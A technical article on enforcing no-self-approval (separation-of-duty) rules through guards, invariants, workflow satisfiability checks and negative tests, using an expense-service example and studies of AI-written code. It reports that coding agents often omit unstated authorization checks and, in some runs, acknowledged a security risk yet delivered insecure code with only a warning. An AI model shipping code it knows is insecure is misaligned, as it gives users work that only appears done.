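# Encoding separation-of-duty rules as tests, property checks and policy-as-code

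## The no-self-approval rule and how generated code omits it

Separation of duty means that no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive task. It is an old control against fraud and error, and auditors often call it segregation of duties. In business software it is most often a no-self-approval rule, which bars people from approving requests they submitted. The rule commonly covers expense claims, supplier payments and requests for system access.

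Banks apply the principle to payments under the name maker-checker. Kotak Bank's *How Bulk Payments and Maker-Checker Improve Financial Control* explains to customers that one user creates a payment instruction and a different, authorised user has to approve it before the bank processes it. Supervisors expect this kind of control. The Bank for International Settlements includes appropriate segregation of duties in its summary of what sound internal control in a bank requires. According to *Control and Mitigation* (2012), part of a central bank's rulebook, people who have conflicting duties without dual control may be able to conceal losses, errors or improper actions.

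### Static and dynamic separation of duty

The principle has two forms, and *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) explains both with the example of a payment. Static separation of duty bans one person from holding two conflicting roles. A person whose role lets them initiate payments may not also hold a role that authorizes them, and an administrator can confirm this from the list of role assignments alone. Dynamic separation of duty bans one person from performing two conflicting actions on the same item, whatever roles they hold. An employee may initiate some payments and authorize others, but may not authorize a payment they initiated.

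Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought static separation could be too rigid for commercial use, costing more than the losses it prevents. Dynamic separation is more flexible, but a program needs both the user's role and identity to enforce it, whereas static separation requires only the role.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, had already shown why organisations need the dynamic form. In Sandhu's example, a clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Supervisors can stand in for clerks during lunch breaks or holidays, but a supervisor who prepared a voucher must not then approve it. A system that checks only roles cannot enforce this. Sandhu remarked that proposals for computerized controls had often missed this requirement, and proposed recording in each voucher who took each step and barring anyone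 already named there from taking another.

The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Simon (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found no single accepted meaning of the term. Some later work on role-based access control also uses "dynamic" more narrowly, for limits on which roles a user can activate within or across sessions. *The Separation of Duty with Privilege Calculus* (2008) attributes this usage to Ferraiolo. A ban on using both the submitter and approver roles in one session would not enforce the no-self-approval rule, which applies to the item, because somebody could still submit a claim on Monday, then log in again on Tuesday and approve it.

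### An expense service with a broken handler

Consider a small expense service. Employees submit expense reports and approvers approve them. Each report has a `report.submitter_id` and a `report.status`, and each approval creates a record with an `approval.approver_id`. Alice is an employee and an approver, Bob is an approver, and Carol is only an employee. The function that handles approval requests looks like this:

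```python
def approve_report(current_user, report_id):
    report = Report.get(report_id)
    if "approver" not in current_user.roles:
        raise Forbidden()
    report.status = "approved"
    report.save()
    Approval.create(report_id=report.id,
                    approver_id=current_user.id)
```

Suppose Alice has user ID 1 and submits report 17, a hotel bill. The service stores the report with `report.submitter_id` equal to 1 and `report.status` equal to "submitted". Alice then sends an approval request for report 17. The handler loads the report and finds "approver" among Alice's roles, so it does not refuse the request. It sets the status to "approved" and stores an approval with `approval.approver_id` equal to 1. Alice has now approved her own hotel bill, because the handler had both IDs but never compared them.

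What the handler lacks is a guard, meaning a check in code or policy that refuses a forbidden action. Leaving aside complications such as delegates and edited reports, which affect the exact form of the rule, the guard takes two lines:

```python
    if report.submitter_id == current_user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
```

The formal model of Ferraiolo and Kuhn makes it easy to locate the mistake. Their rule for authorizing a transaction is

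exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

where AR(s) is the active role of a user s, and TA(r) is the set of transactions that role r may perform. In words, a user can execute transaction t only if t is authorized for the user's active role. They point out that the condition is "only if", so a system may place further restrictions on the transaction. The broken handler treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one.

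A developer, or an AI agent, would normally ship this handler with tests for the role check:

```python
def test_approver_can_approve():
    report = submitted_report(by=carol)
    approve_report(bob, report.id)
    assert Report.get(report.id).status == "approved"

def test_non_approver_cannot_approve():
    report = submitted_report(by=alice)
    with raises(Forbidden):
        approve_report(carol, report.id)
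```

Both tests correctly pass, because Bob may approve Carol's report and Carol may not approve anything. Together they execute every line of the handler and take both branches of its only condition, so a coverage tool, which can measure only lines that exist, would report 100%.

With two possible submitters and three possible callers, there are six cases:

| Submitter | Caller | Broken handler | Correct outcome |
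|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | Bob | allows | allow |
| Carol | Alice | allows | allow |
| Carol | Carol | refuses | refuse |
| Alice | Bob | allows | allow |
| Alice | Carol | refuses | refuse |
| Alice | Alice | allows | refuse |

The handler gives the wrong result only in the last row. Even a test in which Carol tries to approve her own report would pass, because the role check rejects her regardless of who submitted the report.

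### Why the guard goes missing

People who ask for an expense service rarely mention the rule. A typical request is that employees can submit reports and approvers can approve them. Someone in finance would assume that the submitter and approver of any given report are different people, but the request only assigns a role to each action. The handler above implements the request as written.

Without the guard, the service still accepts reports and issues approvals, and no screen shows an error. This matters a good deal when an AI agent does the programming. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent's software runs builds, tests and other analysis, and returns error messages and failing tests to the model, which revises the code. A missing guard produces no error message, and it produces a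 failing test only if somebody has written one for it. Tests that an agent derives from the faulty code are likely to leave out the same rule.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents this pattern in 170 coding-agent failures across many kinds of task. In every confirmed case, the code met the study's first two levels of verification criteria but not the task's security intent. The study counts only failures, so it does not show what share of passing code is unsafe.

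### What audits of generated code have found

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, measured how common security faults are in applications written almost entirely by AI agents. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and leaves the programming to an agent. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 repositories. They filtered these for size, documentation and purpose, then kept only those whose first commit came from an AI agent and in which agents had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of the 9,041 applications left, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public deployment. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from the 984.

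Two auditing agents each examined all 200 applications twice, once with each of two sets of security instructions. These audits yielded 11,150 raw reports, which the researchers merged into 2,125 distinct candidates. A validation agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each fault and tried to build a harmless probe for it, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the authors independently reviewed every remaining candidate and accepted the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. To check for missed vulnerabilities, two researchers who had not helped design the method audited 20 repositories blind. They found nothing new, although a sample of 20 cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 15%.

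Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability. The largest category was broken access control, which covers missing or incomplete authorization checks. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities (28.6% of the total) and affected 64.0% of the applications. About three quarters of the 339 were in backend code, where an approval handler runs.

Deng and colleagues also studied the code and commit history behind each vulnerability, and sorted the causes into three classes:

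- **Memory defects** (160 vulnerabilities): the agent applies a protection in one place and does not carry it to others, or leaves a temporary shortcut in the finished product. One agent added an access-key check to a new group of routes and left 11 older handlers open. An expense service would have the same defect if its ordinary approval handler had the guard and its bulk-approval handler did not.
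- **Objective defects** (274): the agent puts a working demonstration or a quick repair ahead of security. Removing the guard because a developer with a single test account could not get a report approved would be a case of this.
- **Knowledge defects** (752, or 63.4%): neither the agent nor the user recognises what security requires.

Most of the knowledge defects are of a type the study calls hidden security rules, where the code violates a safety requirement that the user's request didn't mention. This type accounts for 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5% of the total, and appears most often in broken access control and injection (attacks that smuggle commands in as data). The approval handler that checks only the role fits this type closely.

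To find out what would help, the researchers took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the fault, and asked an agent to write the same functionality again. They changed one factor at a time and ran each configuration three times per vulnerability, for 1,680 runs. The baseline was a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, with a short prompt and a default harness (the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions). The table shows the share of runs in which the vulnerability came back, for all 70 vulnerabilities and for the 22 that involved hidden security rules.

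| Change from the baseline | All targets | Hidden security rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Harness adds security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% | 24.2% |
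| Weaker model | 39.5% | 40.9% |

Asking the agent to review its own work made no difference to its handling of hidden rules, which is perhaps unsurprising if the rules appear nowhere in the material under review. The detailed prompt made the results considerably worse. From the agents' traces, the researchers concluded that detailed instructions led the agent to follow the specification more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. A team that carefully specifies its approval process but leaves out the no-self-approval rule may face the same problem.

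No configuration removed every vulnerability. In 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and configuration, three identical runs did not all give the same result. In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. These results come from open-source projects with very little human authorship, so they may overstate the problem for teams that review what their agents write.

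A smaller study by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, also points to unstated requirements. They gave eight language models programming requests that left the security requirements vague, omitted details of where the code would run, or conflicted with good security practice. Their 2,700 test cases cover nine programming languages, and each risky prompt has a counterpart with security guidance added. Requests with vague requirements had the highest rate of vulnerable code, 66%, compared with 52% for requests that conflicted with good practice. Adding security guidance cut a model's vulnerability rate by up to 45%. The models date from 2025 and the absolute rates have probably changed since, but the ordering agrees with what Deng and colleagues found in deployed applications.

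Neither study counts self-approval separately. Broken access control includes many other faults, such as letting one customer read another's records, so the 64.0% figure does not estimate how many approval systems lack the guard. The studies support the narrower conclusion that agents often leave out authorization rules nobody stated, and that better prompts and harnesses reduce these omissions but do not eliminate them.

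Deng and colleagues recommend turning recurring implicit requirements into rules that a machine can check at every stage of an agent's work. The no-self-approval rule suits this approach because it is essentially a comparison of two identities, and developers can check it in several ways. A negative test has Alice try to approve her own report and passes only if the application refuses. Property-based tests generate many submitters, approvers and sequences of actions, and check that none ends in a self-approval. A developer can check whether the tests would catch a missing guard by deleting the guard from a copy of the program and running them again. Static analysis examines the source code without running it and can flag approval code that never compares the two IDs. Open Policy Agent moves the rule out of the application into a policy file with its own tests. In Cedar, a language for authorization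 policies, a team can forbid self-approval and then prove that no other policy overrides the ban. Database constraints and run-time guards can block a self-approval when the application tries to record it. Audits search the stored approvals for any in which `approval.approver_id` equals `report.submitter_id`.

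## Stating the rule precisely enough to check

The guard in the previous section compares two IDs in one function, at the moment somebody asks for approval. Tests, policies and audits need a statement of the rule that covers every function and all the stored data. The usual form is an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. For the expense service it reads:

for every report r and every approval a of r: a.approver_id ≠ r.submitter_id

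Alice's approval of her own hotel bill violates the invariant, because both IDs are 1. The invariant also covers changes that the guard doesn't check. Suppose Bob approves Carol's report, and an administrator later changes `report.submitter_id` to Bob's ID by mistake. The guard correctly allowed Bob's approval, but the database now shows a self-approved report.

A report with no approvals satisfies the invariant automatically. A handler could therefore set the status to "approved" without creating an approval record, and the invariant would still hold. A second statement closes this gap:

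for every report r: r.status = "approved" ⇒ r has at least one approval

A published rule of the same kind appears in the work of Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, a specification for collections of documents that AI agents consult. Their Proposition 2 says that for any version v of a document, with author α(v), the person who moves v from draft to published must satisfy

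person ≠ α(v)

The rule applies even to reviewers, who hold the most powerful role. The check runs in the API that changes a document's status, so users cannot bypass it by tampering with the user interface.

The proposition constrains an action, whereas the expense invariant constrains stored records, and this difference matters for audits. Proposition 2 applies only in what ContextNest calls governed mode. In the default mode, authors publish their own documents in one step. A team can switch modes later and keep its old approvals, so an auditor who applied the rule to the whole history would report approvals as violations even though they were legitimate at the time. An expense service that adopts the rule in its third year has the same problem, so its invariant needs a start date.

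### Identifiers that can be compared

The comparison works only if both sides use the same kind of identifier. Suppose the service imports some reports from a payroll system, which fills `report.submitter_id` with employee numbers. Alice is user 1 and employee 4071. When she tries to approve an imported report of her own, the guard compares 4071 with 1 and allows the approval because they differ. The same happens if one system stores the ID as the number 1 and another as the text "1". Email addresses, which Sulpovar and colleagues expect most teams to use, can differ in capitalisation or change when somebody marries.

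Mistakes like these are unusually hard to notice in the no-self-approval rule, because it requires two identifiers to differ. If their formats don't match, the check allows every approval, including self-approvals, and no user is blocked. Most access rules instead require two identifiers to match, such as a rule that lets users open a report only if they own it. A format mismatch there locks people out of their own reports, and they complain.

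Even with consistent identifiers, one person may have two accounts. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a specification for securing the software supply chain, lists this as a way around code review: someone proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from their main one. A common variant uses a robot account that the person controls, and AI agents that act through a person's account raise a similar difficulty. The rule should therefore compare people:

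person(a.approver_id) ≠ person(r.submitter_id)

Here person() looks up the human behind an account, perhaps in the staff directory. The formulas below omit it for readability, but each one needs it.

### Cases the basic rule leaves open

**Edits.** Bob opens Carol's report, changes a taxi fare from 80 to 800 and approves it. Bob did not submit the report, so the basic invariant holds, although he has approved a figure that he wrote. To forbid this, the service has to record everyone who edited the report:

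a.approver_id ∉ {r.submitter_id} ∪ r.editor_ids

Software teams face the same case in code review, and they handle it in different ways. In GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, a proposed change is called a merge request. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, the person who created a merge request cannot approve it by default, but people who added commits (saved changes) to it can, unless an administrator or project maintainer turns on a setting that prevents this. GitLab's own identity team has a stricter rule, set out in the company handbook page *Identity Approvals*. A peer reviewer may fix problems by adding commits, but somebody else must then give the team's approval.

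The list of editors has to be permanent as well. If a colleague rebases a merge request, replaying its commits on top of newer code, the history lists the colleague as the committer. GitLab warns that the original committer may then be able to approve the change. An expense service that stored only the most recent editor would have the same weakness.

Edits made after an approval need their own condition. Carol could submit a fare of 80, wait for Bob's approval and then change it to 800. If each edit gives the report a new version number, the service can count an approval only when

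a.version = r.version

GitLab removes existing approvals by default when someone adds changes, and SLSA's *Source* requires reviewers to have approved the final revision.

**Submitting for someone else.** Carol enters Alice's hotel bill because Alice is travelling. The service records Carol as the submitter, so Alice can approve a payment to herself without breaking the basic rule. The report needs a further field for the person who receives the money:

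a.approver_id ∉ {r.submitter_id, r.claimant_id}

Code review has a close parallel, since one person can write a commit and another can upload it. The feature request *Add option to prevent merge request approval*, on GitLab's tracker, proposes an option to bar people who wrote the commits from approving a merge request, because the existing settings covered only those who opened it or uploaded commits.

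**Delegated approval.** Bob goes on holiday and delegates his approvals to Carol, who then approves her own report as Bob's delegate. If the service stores Bob as the approver, the record looks correct. It should store both the person who acted and the person whose authority they used, here called `approval.authority_id`, and compare the submitter with each:

r.submitter_id ∉ {a.approver_id, a.authority_id}

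The second comparison covers the reverse case, in which Alice submits a report and her own delegate approves it with Alice's authority.

The way a system chooses approvers can also change the rule without anybody intending it. Okta sells software for managing access to systems, and Okta's *Access Request Expected Reviewer Self-Attestation Behavior* explains what happens when the person chosen to approve a request is the one who made it:

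| How the approver is chosen | Result when the approver would be the requester |
|---|---|
| Through a group or its owners | Okta blocks self-approval and leaves the task unassigned |
| As the requester's manager | Okta blocks self-approval and leaves the task unassigned |
| As a delegate | Okta blocks self-approval and leaves the task unassigned |
| By rotation through a team | Okta blocks self-approval, and leaves the task unassigned if the team has no other member |
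| As a specific named user | Okta allows self-approval |
| Through the "Requester" option | Okta allows self-approval |

The "Requester" option is at least an explicit choice, but the risk of naming a specific user is easier to overlook. An administrator who names Alice as the approver for a system also allows her to approve her own request for it. A test that used only group assignment would pass without revealing this.

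**Several approvers.** A company may want two approvals for large claims. Counting approval records is not enough, because Bob might approve twice. The rule has to count different people and leave out the submitter:

|{a.approver_id : a is an approval of r} \ {r.submitter_id}| ≥ 2

This formula supplements the basic invariant. On its own, it would accept a self-approval by Alice as long as two other people had also approved.

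The phrase "two-person approval" is also ambiguous. SLSA accepts either a trusted uploader and one other trusted reviewer, or two different trusted reviewers. Under the first option, the person proposing the change counts as one of the two. A finance department that asks for two-person approval might mean Carol and Bob, or Alice and Bob in addition to Carol.

In longer workflows, each stage may need a different person. Oracle offers a Separation of Duties option for individual stages. When it is on, a user who submitted the request or approved it at another stage cannot claim it at that stage. The documentation lists three exceptions, two of which concern requests that someone has sent back.

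**Resubmission after rejection.** If Bob rejects Carol's report, she must be able to correct it, and Bob should probably be able to review it again. Oracle's first two exceptions allow this. The submitter may reclaim a request that returns to the submission stage, and a stage's earlier approvers may reclaim a request that returns to that stage.

Researchers model such resets with release points, which are places in a workflow where a constraint stops looking back. *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (2019) gives a formal version, in which release points divide an execution into segments and the constraint applies to each segment separately. The choice of what to forget needs some care. Suppose Alice submits her hotel bill, Bob rejects it, and Carol corrects and resubmits it. If a rejection wipes the whole history, Alice is now free to approve the bill. A safer rule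 discards the old approvals but remembers every submitter:

a.approver_id ∉ {s : s submitted r in any round}

**Administrator override.** Oracle's third exception lets users with the Data Manager role claim any request assigned to them, whatever they have approved before, so the option does not enforce separation for those users. GitLab has a less obvious override. The creator of a merge request can get around the ban on self-approval by editing the request's approval rule, unless the project or the whole installation prevents such edits.

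SLSA recommends that administrators be subject to the same controls as everyone else, and that changes to the controls go through review themselves. It also advises against exceptions in general. In one of its examples, a team waives review for documentation, and an attacker submits a malicious program under the name help.md. The newer SLSA requirements are more lenient in one respect, because they let an organisation exempt trusted robots permanently. If a company does need an override for expenses, it can at least require a second person to authorize it:

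a.approver_id ≠ r.submitter_id, or (a.override_by ≠ null and a.override_by ≠ r.submitter_id)

**A missing submitter.** An imported report may have no submitter, or the service may have erased the ID when it deleted an account. In Python, comparing an empty value with Alice's ID gives "not equal", so the two-line guard lets her approve. This is called failing open: the program allows an action when data is missing or an error occurs. A program that refuses in those circumstances fails closed. The invariant has to require both values explicitly:

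r.submitter_id ≠ null and a.approver_id ≠ null and a.approver_id ≠ r.submitter_id

In the handler, where the caller has already logged in, only the submitter needs the extra check:

```python
    if (report.submitter_id is None
            or report.submitter_id == current_user.id):
        raise Forbidden()
```

Few organisations will want every one of these conditions. The finance department should decide whether Bob may correct a typing error and still approve the report, because a developer or an AI agent cannot work this out from the code.

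### Is anyone left who may approve?

Each added condition removes possible approvers. For a single approval, the service can complete a report only if

approvers \ {r.submitter_id} ≠ ∅

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only approvers and nobody may approve their own report, so only Bob can approve Alice's. If the company also bars people from approving reports they have edited, and Bob corrects a date in Alice's report, nobody can approve it. The same situation occurs in Okta's commercial product, where it leaves tasks unassigned.

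dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, describe what tends to follow. An administrator either grants somebody an extra permission, which violates the intended policy, or cancels the process, which interrupts the business. It is better to find such dead ends before anyone reaches them.

With several steps, the check becomes the workflow satisfiability problem. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2013), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, define it using a set of steps S, a set of users U, a relation A that lists which users are authorized for which steps, and a set of constraints C. A plan π assigns a user π(s) to each step s, and it is valid if every user is authorized for their steps and all the constraints hold. Separation of duty between steps s and t is the constraint π(s)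 ≠ π(t). The problem is to find a valid plan or show that none exists.

Suppose the expense service adds a payment step that only Bob may perform, and the company wants three different people to submit, approve and pay. Alice and Carol can submit, and Alice and Bob can approve. That gives four authorized plans:

| Submit | Approve | Pay | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | Alice | Bob | Yes |
| Carol | Bob | Bob | No, Bob acts twice |
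| Alice | Bob | Bob | No, Bob acts twice |
| Alice | Alice | Bob | No, Alice acts twice |

The workflow is satisfiable, because one valid plan exists. But Alice can never have an expense report paid, since Bob would have to both approve and pay it. Carol's reports can also get stuck, because Bob can approve one without breaking a rule and leave nobody who may pay it.

A system can prevent this by checking ahead at every step. Crampton and Gutin (2013), in *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability*, show how to do this by solving a new instance of the same problem. The system fixes the completed steps to the people who performed them and the requested step to the person asking, then looks for a valid plan for the rest. When Bob asks to approve Carol's report, the system finds no such plan and refuses his request, leaving the approval for Alice. A developer who tests this system needs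 to know that it may refuse a request that involves no self-approval.

### When the check is easy and when it is hard

If every step needs a different person, the problem is a matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist. The steps go on one side of a graph and the users on the other, with a line wherever a user is authorized for a step. A matching is a set of lines in which no two share an endpoint, so a matching that reaches every step gives each one a different authorized user and is therefore a valid plan. In the example above, the lines Submit–Carol, Approve–Alice and Pay–Bob form the only such matching. Once Alice has submitted a report, only Bob is available for the two remaining steps, so no matching can reach them both.

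Crampton and colleagues use the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm to find a largest possible matching. For n users and k steps, it takes time at most proportional to nk√(n + k), so it runs quickly even for a large company.

The problem becomes harder when only some pairs of steps need different people. Suppose a process has four steps (submit, approve, pay and audit), and consecutive steps need different people, as do audit and submit. If everyone is authorized for everything, two people are enough, because one can submit and pay while the other approves and audits. Adding the constraint that the submitter may not pay raises the minimum to three. A matching algorithm would require four people in both cases, because it assigns each person at most one step.

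Deciding which steps can share a person is the same problem as graph colouring, where the task is to decide whether a given number of colours is enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A colouring problem becomes a workflow if each point is a step, each connection is a "different person" constraint and each colour is a user authorized for every step. A valid plan for the workflow is then a valid colouring, so any method that solved all such workflows would also solve graph colouring. Deciding whether three colours are enough is already NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Wang and Li used this argument in 2010 to show that workflow satisfiability is NP-hard even when every constraint is a "different person" rule.

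This is less of an obstacle in practice, because real workflows have few steps. Trying every plan for 100 users and 6 steps would mean checking 100⁶, or a trillion, assignments. For "different person" constraints, Crampton and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows as 2ᵏ(c + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of steps, c the number of constraints and n the number of users. For the same workflow, that comes to roughly 640,000. They also prove that any step with at least k authorized users can be left until last, because the other steps can occupy at most k − 1 of them. Only steps with fewer authorized users can cause a dead end, and in most companies those are probably the senior approvals.

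A plan that exists on paper may still depend on one person being at work. Researchers call a workflow resilient if it can finish despite a given number of absences, and dos Santos and Ranise distinguish absences before the process starts from those that occur while it is running. For a single approval, the service can tolerate t absent approvers if

|approvers \ {r.submitter_id}| > t

The left-hand side is 1 for Alice's reports, so the service cannot tolerate any absence. The company should therefore appoint a third approver before Bob takes a holiday.

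## Negative tests that try to self-approve

The most direct way to check the written rule is with a negative test that tries to break it. A first version for the expense service might look like this:

```python
def test_nobody_can_approve_their_own_report():
    report = submitted_report(by=carol)
    with raises(Forbidden):
        approve_report(carol, report.id)
```

The test has the right name, but it passes on the broken handler because the role check rejects Carol. This is a vacuous pass, in which a test passes for a reason unrelated to the rule it should check. The mistake is easy to make because test data often gives each user a single role, and Carol looks like a typical expense submitter.

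The test needs a user who passes the role check. If Alice replaces Carol in both places, the broken handler approves the report without raising an exception, so the test fails, as it should.

In *4-eye checker user can approve their own make command*, a bug report for the open-source banking platform Apache Fineract, the reporter turned on maker-checker and created a role with permission both to make and to check journal entries. A user with that role could approve their own entry. A tester who gave each user only one of the two permissions would have missed the fault. The report was still open in November 2025.

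### Showing that the refusal had the right cause

Even with Alice, a refusal has several possible causes. The test data may have left the report as a draft, or a colleague who tidied up the test users may have removed Alice's approver role. A positive control rules out such causes. It is a matching permitted action that must succeed, and this test needs two:

- Bob approves the report that Alice could not, which shows that the report was ready for approval.
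- Alice approves a report of Carol's, which shows that her approver role works.

If both succeed, the remaining explanation for the refusal is that Alice submitted the report herself.

The test also has to check what the service stored. Suppose a developer adds the guard in the wrong place:

```python
    report.status = "approved"
    report.save()
    if report.submitter_id == current_user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
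```

Alice gets an error message, but the database now contains an approved report, and a payment job that looks for approved reports will pay her. Some web frameworks undo database changes when a request ends in an error, but they cannot recall a payment instruction the handler has already sent to a bank.

The full test checks the report, the approvals and the payments:

```python
def test_alice_cannot_approve_her_own_report():
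    report = submitted_report(by=alice)
    with raises(Forbidden):
        approve_report(alice, report.id)

    run_pending_jobs()
    assert Report.get(report.id).status == "submitted"
    assert Approval.count(report_id=report.id) == 0
    assert Payment.count(report_id=report.id) == 0

    # Positive controls
    approve_report(bob, report.id)
    assert Report.get(report.id).status == "approved"

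    other = submitted_report(by=carol)
    approve_report(alice, other.id)
    assert Report.get(other.id).status == "approved"
```

The test calls `run_pending_jobs()` because payments usually start in the background. Without that call, the test would check for a payment before the service could create one, and would find none even if the handler had requested it. The test also accepts only `Forbidden`. If it accepted any exception, a misspelt field name that crashed the handler would count as a refusal.

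The table shows the result of each check, starting from a fresh report, for the broken handler, the correct one and two other faulty versions. The "late guard" handler saves before it checks, and the "refuses everyone" handler rejects every request.

| Check | Broken | Late guard | Refuses everyone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol cannot approve her own report | pass | pass | pass | pass |
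| Alice cannot approve her own report | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| Alice's attempt leaves the records unchanged | **fail** | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Bob can approve Alice's report | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Alice can approve Carol's report | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

Carol's test passes in every column, so on this route it cannot tell any of the four handlers apart.

### Covering every route to approval

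The tests so far call one function. Most applications have several ways to move a report to "approved", and a guard on one does not protect the others.

Jha's *CVE-2026-71509* describes a fault of this kind that the security company CodeAnt AI found in Dolibarr, an open-source accounting and expenses program. Dolibarr's dedicated approval route correctly refused a test account that could only file claims. The researchers then used the same account on the general edit route, which exists for corrections such as a wrong date. They set the account's own claim to approved and entered the account as its approver, and Dolibarr accepted both changes. The same edit worked on a subordinate's claim. When they read the records back, both claims, worth €12,000 in total, were in the list awaiting payment. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-71509*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the fault affects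 versions before 24.0.0.

Devolutions Server, which manages access to passwords and remote machines, had a similar problem. According to OpenCVE's *Authorization Bypass in Devolutions Server Access Request Endpoint* (2026), users with few privileges could approve their own access requests by directly calling the route that sets a request's status.

The Dolibarr account had no approver permission, so it corresponds to Carol, not Alice. Carol's test doesn't reveal the fault in the broken handler, but on a route without any role check her attempt would succeed and expose the fault. Both attempts are therefore worth running on every route.

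Alice's attempts need to vary with the route:

| Route | What Alice does | Fault this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Single approval | Approves her own report | The handler never compares the two IDs |
| Bulk approval | Approves a batch with Carol's report first and her own second | The handler checks only the first report |
| General edit | Sets her own report's status to "approved" | The handler treats the status as an ordinary field |
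| Administrator page | Approves her own report after the test makes her an administrator | Administrators skip the guard |
| Import | Uploads a file in which her own report is already approved | The importer copies the status from the file |
| Background job | Schedules the approval of her own report for later | The guard compares her ID with the job's account |

A bulk handler may reasonably approve Carol's report, skip Alice's and return a success message, so the shared test should check the stored records for each route, not the response. The general edit route also needs a different positive control, such as a permitted edit to a date, because nobody should be able to approve a report through that route.

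A list like this goes out of date when somebody adds a route. Most web frameworks can list their own routes, so a test can compare that list with the team's:

```python
def test_every_route_has_a_decision():
    found = app.routes() | app.jobs() | app.importers()
    assert found == set(SELF_APPROVAL_ATTEMPTS) | CANNOT_APPROVE
```

`SELF_APPROVAL_ATTEMPTS` maps each route that might approve a report to a function that tries to approve Alice's own report as Alice. `CANNOT_APPROVE` lists all the other routes. If a developer or an AI agent adds a route, the test fails until someone adds that route to one of the two lists. The comparison should include routes meant only to read data, because approval links in emails often use them.

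The weakness is that someone can put a route in the wrong list. Dolibarr's edit route, for example, looks unable to approve anything. Jha recommends testing a workflow status like an action wherever a general route can write to it. This suggests that tests should attempt self-approval through every route that accepts report fields, whatever the route's intended purpose.

### What automated identity swapping covers

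Software can automate some of this testing with several users. Barach (2026), in *AuthProbe*, presents a scanner for a related fault, in which an application lets one user read another user's records. The scanner needs at least two accounts and an OpenAPI document, which is a machine-readable description of an application's routes. It then works in four steps:

1. It finds pairs of routes in which one lists records and the other returns a single record.
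2. It calls the listing route as each user and treats the results as that user's own records.
3. It fetches every record as its owner, which serves as a positive control.
4. It requests the same record as another user, and reports a leak if the request succeeds and the response contains the requested ID.

AuthProbe also tries nearby ID numbers and requests without a login. Barach tested it on two small recruitment services built for the test, one vulnerable and one corrected, each with two users who had three job applications apiece. On the vulnerable service it reported seven high-severity findings and one of medium severity. Six of the high-severity findings were reads of the other user's applications, and the other came from stepping through consecutive ID numbers. It reported nothing on the corrected service. A scan of the vulnerable service took 16 milliseconds with one application per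 user and 114 milliseconds with fifty, which is fast enough to run on every build. Barach has not yet tried it on real services, so its detection rate there is unknown.

Swapping users in this way does not produce a self-approval test, because AuthProbe pairs each user only with records that belong to somebody else. Applied to approvals, the same method would have Bob approve Alice's report and then flag this permitted action as a fault. It would never have Alice approve her own report. AuthProbe also only reads data, and it has no model of roles, so it could not identify Alice as a better choice than Carol.

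A scanner for self-approval could reuse the steps that find routes and owners. It would then have to pair each approver with their own reports and call the routes that change data. It would still miss background jobs, because an OpenAPI document does not normally list them.

### Where the expected outcome comes from

The tests above take their expected outcomes from the written rule. The source of a test's expected outcome is called its oracle. An AI agent given only the broken handler and a request for tests has to use the code as its oracle. It might then write a test that expects Alice to succeed in approving her own report. That test would pass today and fail as soon as somebody added the guard.

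Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much the oracle matters. Language models wrote small Python functions from short descriptions that left out some of the requirements. For example, the description of a function that limits a number to a range omitted what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. A separate model then wrote tests without seeing the code. The researchers used the same test-writing model throughout but varied its instructions. They sent failing tests back so the code could be repaired, then evaluated the final code with a hidden set of hand-written tests.

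Of 48 first drafts, 30 were faulty. The tests caught very different numbers of them:

| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 |
| Description only, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Description, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| Description, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
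| Full specification as a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 |

Turning the paragraph into a list added only three percentage points, so most of the difference came from the content of the specification. After one round of repair, 100% of the functions were correct with the list of rules, but only 60% were with the edge-case instruction. In another comparison, the gap was 38 points for each of three Claude models, even though the edge-case condition had an extra round of repair. The gap was 28 points when GPT-5.3-codex did all the work and 19 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

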